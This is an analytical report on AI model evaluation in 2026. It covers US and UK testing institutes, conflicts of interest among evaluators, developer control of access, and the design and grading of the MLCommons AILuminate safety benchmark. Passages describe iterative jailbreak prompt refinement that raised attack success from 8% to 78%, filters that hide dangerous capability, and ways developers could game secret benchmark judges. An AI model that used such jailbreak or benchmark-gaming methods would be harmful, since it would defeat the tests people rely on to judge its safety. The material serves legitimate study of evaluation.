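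The lack of public reports on American models may be due partly to the terms on which CAISI got the models, and not only to Cairncross's instruction. The Congressional Research Service notes that NIST's earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

### New name, new superiors

Fall resigned on July 20. Officials gave no reason, according to Quartz (2026). Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026) reports that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head. Khanna's letter, citing press reports, describes both Fall and Burns as directors whom the White House had "abruptly ousted", but the public record supports that description much better for Burns.

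On September 10, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the voluntary testing framework was still not public, more than a month after the White House completed it. Later that month, Trump and the leading AI companies agreed on a safety accord. Days later, he created a Super Intelligence Force, which reports to him and his chief of staff, to coordinate the government's dealings with the industry, according to the Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Trump had begun to call AI "super intelligence", and by late October CAISI had become CAISSI.

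The renaming did not change the centre's official role much. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still describes it as the industry's main government contact for testing. The reporting line may have changed more. The Associated Press reported on November 8 that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

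### The administration's case and its critics

The administration describes the changes as coordination. A spokeswoman said many agencies contribute to the president's AI agenda and work closely together. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity and keep America's lead.

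A former official gave a more substantial defence in CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*. The official said that companies did "a lot of hand holding" in earlier tests and explained what they expected a model to do, but that the agencies now feel ready to examine the model themselves. If so, giving the work to security agencies makes the government less dependent on developers. Secrecy also protects the hacking tasks from contamination.

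Objections have come from both parties. In a letter to the White House, Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) supported the NSA's role but asked that CAISI be allowed to continue publishing where possible. He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's public reports had warned businesses about security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) accepts that few people would object to the order's cybersecurity aims taken separately, but criticises its lack of transparency.

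OpenAI also called for CAISI to get more money and responsibilities in June. It may value the centre's expertise, as its global affairs chief said. It also has a commercial interest, because companies might worry that security officials would judge a model risky and slow its release, as analysts told The Wall Street Journal. Sacks opposed a heavy testing process whoever ran it.

Critics of the White House reporting line told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. The new reporting line gives the White House an opportunity to interfere, but it is not evidence that anyone has changed a result.

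### The British comparison

UK AISI is also close to political power. It has been part of the Cabinet Office since July. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The government also removed bias from the institute's remit in 2025. The institute still publishes critical findings about the leading American models, which suggests that being near the centre of government does not by itself stop an evaluator from publishing criticism. Britain announced its institute's move, whereas the American arrangement is informal and became known through anonymous sources.

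Reports on the two institutes' budgets differ mostly because they count the American institute's funding differently. The Associated Press's ratio of one to eight is based only on CAISI's regular $10 million a year, which implies a British budget of about $80 million. Transformer reports that the British institute has almost six times as much as CAISI, but it credits CAISI with about $15 million, which implies a British budget of just under $90 million. The extra $5 million is half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund, so the Associated Press's ratio is the better guide to regular funding.

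Transformer also argues that UK AISI has more influence than CAISI. The system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable credit UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. This is imperfect evidence, because developers choose what to include in system cards and CAISI may have shared findings privately. Like CAISI, UK AISI has no regulatory powers, but it works with regulators and the UK's cybersecurity agency.

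Congress has considered making CAISI's position more secure. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write its duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million, about a quarter of the British institute's budget. The draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million. A law would make it harder for a hostile administration to close the centre, but the president's officials could still choose its director.

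### Who pays for the tests

The best-known funding dispute concerns FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics problems that Epoch AI announced in November 2024, with contributions from more than 60 mathematicians. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, when no earlier model had solved more than about 2%. Epoch revised its paper the same day to acknowledge OpenAI's support.

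Few people noticed that OpenAI had funded Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark until critics pointed it out online in January 2025. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, confirmed this and said that OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions. The contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing OpenAI's involvement until around the launch of o3, so some of the mathematicians had contributed without knowing who was paying. Besiroglu called this a mistake and said that Epoch should have negotiated harder. He added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material, and that Epoch was keeping a set of problems that OpenAI had not seen.

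These facts establish a conflict of interest, but they don't prove that OpenAI trained on the problems. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored only about 10% when Epoch tested it. The lower score doesn't prove cheating either, because the released version was a different model from the one OpenAI had tested in December, and Epoch used a different set of problems. If OpenAI had disclosed its role at the start, readers of the 25% figure could have asked immediately for a score on the unseen problems.

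Epoch is a non-profit, so non-profit status does not guarantee an evaluator's independence. METR, another non-profit, has a stricter policy. It says it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free model access and computing credits. Refusing payment removes the most obvious reason to please a developer, but METR still needs those companies to give it access to their models.

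Scale AI built DualChem, the chemistry benchmark, under a cooperative research agreement with the US centre, announced in February 2025. FedScoop reports that experts selected the 600 questions and that evaluators with doctorates reviewed them. Scale tested about 30 models and expected them to refuse more often where the risk was high and the benefit low, but it found no such pattern.

A government that chooses the subject of a test, as it did with DualChem, can prevent a developer from steering it towards flattering questions. But Scale has a commercial interest in selling more tests, and its policy head, Max Fenkell, said that the company could build similar ones for any subject the government cares about. Scale also has a financial tie to Meta, which bought a 49% stake in the company in June 2025 and whose models a benchmark of leading systems would normally include.

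FrontierMath tests only capability, and a high score is good publicity. DualChem tests both capability, by scoring how accurately models answer, and safety, by recording whether they answer questions they have recognised as risky. Scale's researchers say they were interested in how much a model helps a novice, but measuring that would take an uplift study with human participants.

Philanthropy pays for much of the non-profit work, which Leicht sees as a political weakness. Some foundations fund both evaluation organisations and the policy groups that lobby for compulsory evaluations, so opponents can say that the lobbyists are creating work for their colleagues. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, for example, gave early funding to the evaluator Apollo Research and is the main funder of the publication Transformer, which has argued for a stronger CAISI. Transformer discloses this,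 and the connection does not make its reporting wrong.

In another of Leicht's examples, Dan Hendrycks helped draft SB 1047, a 2024 California AI safety bill, while involved in Gray Swan, a company that sells evaluations. Hendrycks resolved the conflict of interest, but Leicht thinks the bill had already lost support because of it. Leicht would prefer evaluators to be ordinary businesses without a political mission, with government institutes and civil society deciding which tests to order. Evaluators would then stop appearing to lobby for their own income only if developers were not also major customers.

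### Why developers have the upper hand over access

Anyone can test a model after release by paying for it like other customers. Evaluators want more access than customers get, and for closed models only the developer can provide it.

| Term of access | Why evaluators want it | What a developer can limit |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Findings can still change the model or its release date | The number of days before launch |
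| Safeguards | Tests show what the model can do if someone gets past its filters | Access to the filtered product only |
| Depth | Internal data and staff interviews show things that a model's answers do not | The ability to send prompts and read replies |
| Publication | Outsiders can check the conclusions | Redactions, confidentiality terms or prior review |

Filters can hide most of a model's dangerous ability from a test. If a model can solve 70 of 100 hacking tasks but its filters block nine in ten requests, a test of the public version would find about seven successes. That figure reflects the risk from an ordinary user, but not from someone who steals the model or finds a reliable jailbreak. According to Edwards, developers often gave CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed.

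Evaluators can download open-weight models, so they don't need the developer to give them access. CAISI completed its GLM-5.2 assessment 22 days after Z.ai released the model and did not need Z.ai's permission to publish. This makes it easier to criticise Chinese developers in public than American ones, whatever the evaluator's politics.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues write in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that developers usually grant deeper access through individually negotiated contracts that the public rarely sees. Developers can strongly influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the evaluator publishes. In an unusually public example, the government's review period fell from 90 days to 30 during negotiations over Executive Order 14409.

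A developer can influence an evaluator without making any threat. Suppose, as an invented example, that an evaluator expects to test ten more of a company's models and values each test at one unit. It would gain two units by publishing a harsh finding in full instead of softening it, but would lose ten units if the company then withdrew access. Full publication is worthwhile only if the chance of losing access is below 20%. An evaluator that suspects a 25% chance will soften the finding, even if the developer has said nothing. Missing evidence of pressure therefore does not settle whether dependence affects results. A legal right of access would remove the risk of losing it.

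METR's work at Anthropic shows the value and limits of deep access. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, METR used the company's internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research. The evaluation measured the company's progress rather than a model's benchmark score, and nobody could have done it from public information.

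Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. This is plausible, because rivals could use details of how a laboratory became faster. But the redactions also suit Anthropic commercially. Outsiders cannot see the redacted evidence, so they cannot judge how much of it was sensitive and have to trust METR's reading of it.

METR told readers about the redactions and said in a separate review that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. An evaluator that only wanted to keep its access would have had reason to leave out both points. But Anthropic had agreed to let METR in, and a company with more to hide could have refused, so the case provides little evidence about developers that grant less access.

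### Proposals for more independent assessment

The Federation of American Scientists wants the Department of Defense to designate federally funded research centres as assessors under Executive Order 14409. Its candidates include centres run by MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Carnegie Mellon University. These centres have secure buildings and experience in cybersecurity, and they do not depend on developers' money because their agreements with the government restrict outside work. They would check the evaluation standards, but federal agencies would still make the final decision, much as they do when approving cloud services for government use.

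This would give a second group of experts a chance to find the NSA's mistakes. It would do less about political pressure, because the assessors would work for some of the agencies whose judgements they were checking. Developers could still refuse to take part, and the public would still not see the classified results.

The Federation also proposes that NIST publish criteria for "trusted partners", the companies that get early access to covered models. The order sets no criteria, so a bank or power company that the government turns down cannot tell whether it fell short on security or on political connections. Publishing the criteria would reveal nothing about the hacking tasks, so this proposal is the hardest to oppose on security grounds.

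Brundage and colleagues propose private audits of the whole company, including its security and how it makes safety decisions. Four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) would indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What it involves | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | Starting point for all leading developers |
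| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, a view of risks across the company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough access to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The levels would show how much access evaluators had, because a developer that only let them send prompts could not claim the same assurance as one that opened its records. Redactions would continue, since Brundage and colleagues expect boards, executives and sometimes regulators to read the full audit while the public gets a summary, much as happened with METR's assessment.

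Payment is harder to solve, because an auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. They also call for a body to oversee auditors, like the one that oversees auditors of American listed companies, and for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Several co-authors work for organisations that could sell or carry out these audits, such as METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, so they have a stake in the proposal as well as expertise.

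The September accord and the draft Great American AI Act include parts of the idea in a weaker form. In the accord, companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" to assess whether their systems work as intended. The administration has not said how it will monitor compliance, according to the Associated Press. The draft act would have the US centre license independent auditors and would require leading developers to hire one, but developers could ignore the auditor's recommendations.

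### Whether evaluators mainly lend legitimacy

Some people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI think evaluation bodies do more harm than good. They argue that a test can prevent harm only if a bad result forces a company to act, and that almost no rules require this, while companies can cite their outside evaluators as proof that they are responsible. They also argue that evaluators reverse the burden of proof, because the public has to show that a model is dangerous when the developer should have to show that it is safe. Staff move between developers and evaluators, and critics say some insiders are afraid to speak out because they could lose access.

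Leicht, who supports evaluations, shares part of this concern, arguing that each alarming result that changes nothing makes the next one easier to ignore. Leicht wrote around the end of 2024 that no country required a new model to achieve particular results before release. China was already at least a partial exception, because officials there expected public services to meet set pass rates on test questions. The criticism still applies in the United States, where Transformer found that CAISI was as peripheral to the government's delay and later approval of GPT-5.6 as it had been to the export controls on Mythos and Fable.

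Defenders reply that a regulator needs people who know how to test models before it can enforce a rule, and that this expertise takes years to build. They also point out that the EU now requires evaluations of models with systemic risk, and that California and New York have passed laws on the most advanced models. In finance, too, staff often move between firms and their regulators, who need people who understand the firms. Defenders therefore want critics to identify specific decisions an evaluator got wrong, instead of inferring bias from someone's former employer.

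That is a fair demand when an evaluator's work is public. It is much harder to meet when confidentiality terms cover the work, because outsiders cannot see the decisions most likely to show undue influence. The vulnerabilities that UK AISI found in GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable show that evaluators can give developers useful information. The developers also report these findings in their system cards, which makes the companies look careful, so both sides can cite them.

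Evaluators would still be needed if the burden of proof shifted to developers. A developer that had to prove its model safe would submit its own tests and arguments, and somebody with enough access and expertise would have to check them. The critics' proposal would change the default, so that a model stays unreleased when the evidence is inconclusive.

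## What makes rival parties accept a shared benchmark

Buyers cannot compare two models if each developer wrote its own test. A shared benchmark allows the comparison, but a developer that joins one gives up some control over the questions, the grading and when bad results come out. The consortium MLCommons has tried to overcome developers' reluctance to join by writing its safety benchmark, AILuminate, with the companies whose models it grades. It released version 1.0 in December 2024. Governments and researchers have tried other approaches, including free software, joint tests, reporting rules and law.

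### Who wrote AILuminate

MLCommons grew out of MLPerf, a community that began comparing the speed of AI hardware and software in 2018. It is legally an American trade association. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger et al., 2025) reports that MLCommons's board balances academia, small companies and large ones. Its partner on the AILUMINATE benchmark, the AI Verify Foundation, belongs to a Singapore government agency.

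Anyone could join the working group, though most members were researchers and engineers. They worked in eight teams with volunteer leaders and settled design questions, including the choice of hazards, by consensus. MLCommons' contractors made most of the business and infrastructure decisions. The three chairs came from Google, Stanford and Eindhoven University of Technology.

The launch page, MLCommons' *A collaborative, transparent approach to safer AI*, lists about 65 organisations whose people took part, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA. By May 2026 the list in MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* had grown to about 85 and included Amazon and Google, but not xAI or the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. A company is listed because its employees helped, which does not mean it agreed to publish its grades.

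### Agreement on 12 hazards

AILuminate tests for 12 kinds of hazardous content in three groups:

- physical hazards: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons
- non-physical hazards: non-violent crimes, intellectual property, defamation, hate and privacy
- contextual hazards: sexual content, and specialised advice about health, law, money or elections

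Most of the 12 hazards in the MLCommons standard are easy to agree on, because few companies would defend a model that helps people commit violent crimes. Ghosh and colleagues also present the list as a minimum and expect some providers to be stricter, so no member had to give up a tougher rule. Organisations that apply the standard can leave out contextual hazards irrelevant to their product, but MLCommons' official test always includes all 12.

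Under the rules for specialised advice, raters check whether an answer about medicine or law carries a disclaimer and ignore whether it is true. This avoids disputes over accuracy, which would be much harder to settle. A response that recommends a dangerous dose passes this category if it adds "ask your doctor", while accurate advice without a disclaimer fails.

MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* explains that bias is missing from the list because it takes a longer conversation to detect. This is only partly convincing, because an MLCommons team is developing a bias test from pairs of single prompts that differ only in a person's gender. The team has limited the test to stereotypes about men and women in English-speaking American settings, which suggests that the breadth of the subject was a large part of the difficulty.

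Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that MLCommons held no public comment period, and that the standard's international authors wrote it in American English, following American cultural norms. The consensus therefore covers only the people who joined the working group.

### Public and hidden prompts

MLCommons bought the prompts from outside suppliers. More than 25 organisations came forward or had direct contact with it, six submitted full proposals, and three won contracts. Each wrote about a third of the prompts, spread evenly across the hazards. Half of the prompts imitate a naive user who asks directly for something harmful, and the rest imitate a user who knows a little about AI safety and offers a misleading excuse, such as being a researcher.

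MLCommons drew two random sets of 12,000 prompts from this pool, each with 1,000 prompts per hazard. Developers use the practice set to find weaknesses. The official set determines the grades and is kept secret. MLCommons also keeps reserve prompts to rotate into the official set and to check, by comparison, for signs that models have learned the old ones.

MLCommons describes all 12,000 practice prompts as public on its website, but according to Ghosh and colleagues, only a 10% sample is open for anyone to download, and MLCommons supplies the rest on request. The official set is not perfectly secret, because MLCommons sends the prompts to the developer's or a hosting company's servers when it tests a closed model. MLCommons warns that recorded prompts can easily end up in training data.

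### How the judging works

An ensemble of language models decides whether each response violates the standard. Some are safety filters that MLCommons trained further for this task, and others are general models with special instructions. MLCommons uses several because a single judge might favour its own developer's models. For the training, two contractors had people label responses to practice prompts. Three raters labelled each response and the majority decided, so two mistaken raters could outvote a correct one.

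MLCommons keeps secret which models it uses to evaluate responses and how it combines their ratings. Otherwise a developer could install the same ensemble as a filter in its product, block every response the ensemble flagged, and get a perfect score without being perfectly safe. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the evaluator.

The judges make mistakes in both directions. MLCommons tuned them to miss as few violations as possible, so they wrongly condemn many acceptable responses. Ghosh and colleagues argue that this matters less than it seems, because the judges make the same mistakes on the reference models that set the scale. That is only partly right. Suppose, as an invented example, that the judges catch every violation but also condemn 10% of acceptable responses. If *t* is the true violation rate, the measured rate is

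*t* + 0.1 × (1 − *t*)

A reference system with a true violation rate of 10% would have a measured rate of 19%. A system with a true rate of 2%, a fifth of the reference system's, would have a measured rate of 11.8%, about three fifths of the reference system's. A system with a true rate of 30%, three times the reference system's, would have a measured rate of 37%, less than twice the reference system's. The error makes safe and unsafe systems look more alike, which pushes grades towards the middle.

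### Turning a violation rate into a grade

A system's score is the percentage of its responses that violate the standard:

S = (unsafe responses / total responses) × 100%

MLCommons divides a system's score, S, by the score of a reference system to get a ratio, S\* = S / S(ref). The reference comes from the two best-scoring "accessible" models, meaning models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights. For each hazard, and for the overall grade, MLCommons uses the worse of their two scores.

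The published English cut-offs for the weapons hazard imply a reference score of 24.4%. A system that gives 110 violating responses to the 1,000 weapons prompts would score 11%, so its S\* would be 11 / 24.4, or 0.45. That earns "Very Good", as does any ratio up to 0.5.

| Grade | Rule | Violating responses to 1,000 English weapons prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | S no higher than 0.1% | 0 or 1 |
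| Very Good | S\* up to 0.5 | 2 to 122 |
| Good | S\* between 0.5 and 1.5 | 123 to 365 |
| Fair | S\* from 1.5 to just under 3 | 366 to 731 |
| Poor | S\* of 3 or more | 732 or more |

A buyer who sees "Very Good" would probably not guess that the system was judged to have failed one in nine weapons prompts. The true rate is probably lower because the judges over-count, and an answer can count as a violation if it endorses such weapons without explaining how to build one.

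The test version in Simplified Chinese shows how lenient relative grading can become. The cut-offs in MLCommons' report on one anonymous system imply a reference score of nearly 60% on weapons. A system that failed every weapons prompt would have an S\* of about 1.7 and earn "Fair". On nine of the 12 hazards, no system could score badly enough to be graded "Poor". MLCommons labels this version a demo and warns that its scores are still changing, so the figures are better evidence about the formula than about Chinese-language models.

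Relative grades are easier for rivals to accept than absolute ones, partly because members do not have to agree on how many dangerous answers are tolerable, a value judgement that no committee could easily settle. By design, at least two accessible models always earn "Good" or better. The bands are also wide enough that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its cheaper GPT-4o mini got the same overall grade, so neither the company nor its customers have to explain a small difference between them. This appeal to members is inferred from the design, since the working group's stated aim was a grade that non-experts could use and that matched what current technology can achieve.

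The drawback is that the grade "Good" has no fixed meaning. MLCommons' FAQ describes it as a "competitive" level of safety in one answer and the "minimum acceptable" level in another. If the reference models got worse in a later version, every other system's grade could improve without any change in its behaviour. Ghosh and colleagues instead expect better reference models to raise the standard over time.

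### The published results

In September 2025, MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* listed English grades for 15 systems. None was "Excellent".

| Grade | Systems |
|---|---|
| Very Good | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemma 2 9B, Phi 3.5 MoE |
| Good | Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 3.1 8B, Phi 3.5 Mini, and Mistral Large and Ministral 8B with output moderation |
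| Fair | Mistral Large and Ministral 8B without it |
| Poor | OLMo 7B |

Adding a filter raised both Mistral models from "Fair" to "Good", so a grade describes a particular product set-up and may not hold for a company that uses the model without the filter. The only "Poor", the worst grade, went to OLMo, an older model from a non-profit, so no commercial developer in the list received it. MLCommons had included OLMo as a control to show that the test was hard.

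MLCommons chose most of these systems because their developers were of the greatest public interest, but it also offered sponsors the option of being included in the results. In response to concerns about conflicts of interest, it says that its directors have a legal duty to the organisation, that an open process defines the tests, and that several outside companies write the prompts. These are reasonable safeguards against biased tests, but they do less to prevent a biased selection of systems.

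The French results show how a developer can avoid a published grade. MLCommons graded only three systems in French: Mistral Large with a filter earned "Very Good", and Gemma 2 9B and Phi 3.5 Mini earned "Good". It also named three systems, from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA, that met its criteria but whose providers had forbidden benchmarking or asked for their results to be left out. NVIDIA had people in the working group and employed the AILuminate paper's first author, so helping to write the test did not commit the company to publishing a result.

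### The versions of 2026

By May 2026 MLCommons counted 59,624 prompts, 477 test images and 109 benchmarked models across its AILuminate tests. The public can identify far fewer of these models. The Chinese demo lists 15 systems by number instead of name, with three rated "Very Good", ten "Good" and two "Fair". MLCommons also withholds names in its jailbreak benchmark, on which it has tested 39 models.

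The schedule has slipped. AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024) reports that Mattson, MLCommons' president and one of the three chairs, said at the launch that French, Chinese and Hindi would follow in 2025. French arrived in February 2025. In June 2026 MLCommons still had public results only for English and French. Its page described Chinese and Hindi as in development, but also listed Chinese among the languages covered. MLCommons had aimed to finish version 1.0 of the jailbreak benchmark in the first quarter of 2026. In February it published a method for classifying attacks, which MLCommons (2026) stressed was not a benchmark release, and the June page still offered the draft version 0.5.

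This delay matters because testing a model with ordinary prompts reveals little about how it handles determined attackers. In a preliminary study for MLCommons, the French company PRISM Eval let a program repeatedly improve its prompts against a target model. The prompts' success rate rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. PRISM Eval builds such tools and so has an interest in the result, but Ghosh and colleagues agree that an expert attacker would get many more unsafe answers than AILuminate's users do.

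### Other routes to a shared test

Inspect, the UK AISI's free software, already contains many public benchmarks and requires much less of its users than AILuminate does. An evaluator supplies a set of questions, a procedure for the model to follow and a scoring rule, and Inspect runs them and records each step in a standard log. CAISI runs it too, so the British and American centres share tools even where their governments disagree about which dangers matter, and neither had to accept the other's definition of harm. Because evaluators don't have to agree on a definition of harm and still choose their own test conditions, Inspect does not produce a shared verdict.

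**Joint government tests.** Government institutes formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024, with members from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. At the end of 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety" from its name as the British and American institutes had already done.

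In one part of a joint test described by UK AISI, participants examined whether AI agents leak sensitive information or assist with fraud. They tested two models as agents, one open-weight and one closed, and used two more to judge the agents' behaviour. They worked in nine languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu, to see whether the results held outside English. The test suits institutes that want to know whether an automatic judge is as reliable in Telugu as in English. But the participants called the models A, B, C and D, so buyers can't tell which products the results describe.

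UK AISI and CAISI named Kimi K3 in their joint report on the model, but its weights are open, so they did not depend on the developer's cooperation. The whole network has so far agreed mostly on methods, such as its advice to specify experiments in advance.

STREAM, a reporting checklist for chemical and biological tests, lets developers choose their own tests and covers only whether they report enough detail to interpret the results. Canada's government gives similar advice in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which recommends that evaluators explain what they measured and how, and whether the result describes one attempt or a user who asks the same question in hundreds of ways.

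This route protects secrets and costs little, but developers can follow the easy parts and skip the rest. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) found this pattern among researchers. In a pilot sample of ten AI alignment papers, nine discussed their limitations seriously, one met the disclosure standard, and none cited an independent check of its main claim. These figures are rough because the sample is tiny and Navaie, who is proposing a new reporting code, coded it alone. The true share of papers with an independent check could still be as high as about 28%.

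Laws and contracts can compel a developer to run a test, but the Chinese, EU and American rules don't prescribe a common set of questions. Two Chinese services, for example, could both pass with different questions. Officials who want comparable results still need someone to write a common test.

A state body can set up a shared benchmark itself. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, has invited Chinese companies to register for its own safety assessments. These companies have an obvious reason to take part, though their foreign rivals have little reason to trust the results. This may give China a shared test sooner than an international committee could, but it would be a separate national standard.

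### What each party wants and what it costs

The AILuminate paper records the working group's decisions but not who argued for what, so the table's pairing of demands with concessions is inferred from the final design.

| Demand | Who wants it most | What AILuminate does | How this weakens the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low cost | Small developers and evaluators | Single prompts, automatic judges | No long conversations, and frequent judging errors |
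| Confidentiality | Developers and the test's owner | Black-box access, secret prompts and judges | Outsiders cannot check the questions or verdicts |
| A say in the rules | Members | Consensus on the hazards | Disputed subjects such as bias stay out |
| Comparability | Buyers | One scale within each version and language | Results date quickly, and buyers cannot officially compare them with other tests |
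| Protection from embarrassment | Developers | Rehearsals, opt-outs, anonymous demos, wide grades | The worst results are the least likely to appear |

Letting developers rehearse is the most generous concession. MLCommons' *Technical Users* describes an online practice test that uses the private judges on about half of the full prompt set. The result closely predicts the official grade, and the developer may use it only internally. A developer that rehearses 27 versions and submits the best one should gain nothing from lucky practice scores, because MLCommons says the official prompts are different. But the developer can see how the judges classify individual prompts and tune its model to the patterns it finds.

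MLCommons discourages developers from training on the practice prompts, and it can exclude a developer that raises its score without making its system correspondingly safer. Developers must also sell the same system that MLCommons tested, with the same filters and instructions. Even accidental violations can lead to a permanent ban. Enforcement relies partly on developers' own declarations.

MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* forbid anyone to publish results that are not from the official test or to compare AILuminate results with those of any other benchmark. These rules stop a company from advertising a flattering practice score. They also stop a university researcher from reporting that a popular model did badly on the practice set, or that AILuminate and HarmBench rank the same models differently. Such a comparison would be a useful check on both benchmarks.

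Developers' caution makes sense as a problem of coordination, which is how Navaie describes the adoption of stricter norms in research. Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer gains 2 units from joining a shared test if its main rival also joins, because buyers then compare the two fairly. If it joins alone it loses 2 units, because the only bad results in the news are its own. If the chance that the rival joins is *p*, joining pays when

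2*p* − 2(1 − *p*) > 0, so *p* > 0.5

Suppose a private rehearsal lets the developer fix its worst faults first, cutting the loss from joining alone to 0.5 units. Joining then pays when 2*p* − 0.5(1 − *p*) > 0, or *p* > 0.2, so a hesitant developer is much easier to recruit. Full anonymity, a larger concession, removes the loss but also the gain, since buyers cannot compare models they cannot identify. A law that forces both companies to join brings *p* close to 1 and makes most of the concessions unnecessary.

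### Whether consensus brought adoption

MLCommons' supporters expected that safety benchmarks would be used once rivals agreed on them. Google Research predicted in *Supporting benchmarks for AI safety with MLCommons* (2023) that shared benchmarks would first help research and development, later inform buyers, and eventually help policymakers. It pointed to SPEC and TPC, which had brought order to competition over computer hardware.

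The consensus produced a working test with over 100 models, a growing membership and partnerships with Singapore's AI Verify Foundation and the Indian trade association Nasscom. It has been less successful with the people meant to rely on its grades. MLCommons says that AILuminate informs purchasers and supports policymakers, but its FAQ and results pages name no buyer who chose or rejected a system because of a grade, and no regulator who requires one. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025) carries a statement that both industry and academia can trust the analysis, but the statement comes from the product's own promoters.

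Mentions by outside organisations are weak evidence that a benchmark is used. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, lists AILuminate in its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, but the entry, *AILuminate benchmark v1.0*, only describes the tool. MLCommons considers its benchmark consistent with NIST's risk management framework but acknowledges that the framework never mentions it. Stanford HAI does use the grades, citing them in its AI Index, but as researchers reporting on the field rather than as people deciding what to buy or release.

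The age of the English results is harder to justify. In September 2025 every system on the list dated from 2024, although the working group included the companies that had since released newer models. MLCommons had said when it announced a benchmarking policy that AILuminate needed continual updates to reflect the latest models. Cost, a staff shortage or reluctance could each explain the gap, and MLCommons may have updated the list since then.

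A test written without any consensus was more current. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, used Stanford's HELM Safety in a comparison of AI companies. HELM Safety combines five existing tests, including HarmBench and BBQ, into an average between 0 and 1. The scores in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025), which it retrieved that November, cover models from the same year:

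| Model | HELM Safety average | HarmBench alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| Grok 4 | 0.84 | 0.40 |

xAI stayed out of AILuminate's French results, but its Grok 4 has a score here, and a poor one on harmful requests. HELM has its own faults. Its average makes Grok 4 look only somewhat worse than GPT-5, and models from Z.ai and Alibaba have no score at all. Its prompts are also mostly public, so developers can train on them.

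HELM shows that a safety benchmark can gain outside users without the agreement of the developers it tests, and NVIDIA's opt-out shows that a company can help write a benchmark and still avoid it. Consensus is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for adoption. It may still have benefits that a list of users doesn't show, such as making it harder for a developer with a bad grade to call the test unfair.

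The comparison with computer hardware also has a weakness. The maker of a fast chip gains customers by publishing its speed, and buyers know what a faster machine is worth to them. A developer with a "Very Good" safety grade gains much less if its customers choose models on price and ability, and publishing a "Fair" grade could hurt a developer. Until buyers or regulators attach consequences to the grades, members have more reason to help write the test than to keep submitting their newest models.
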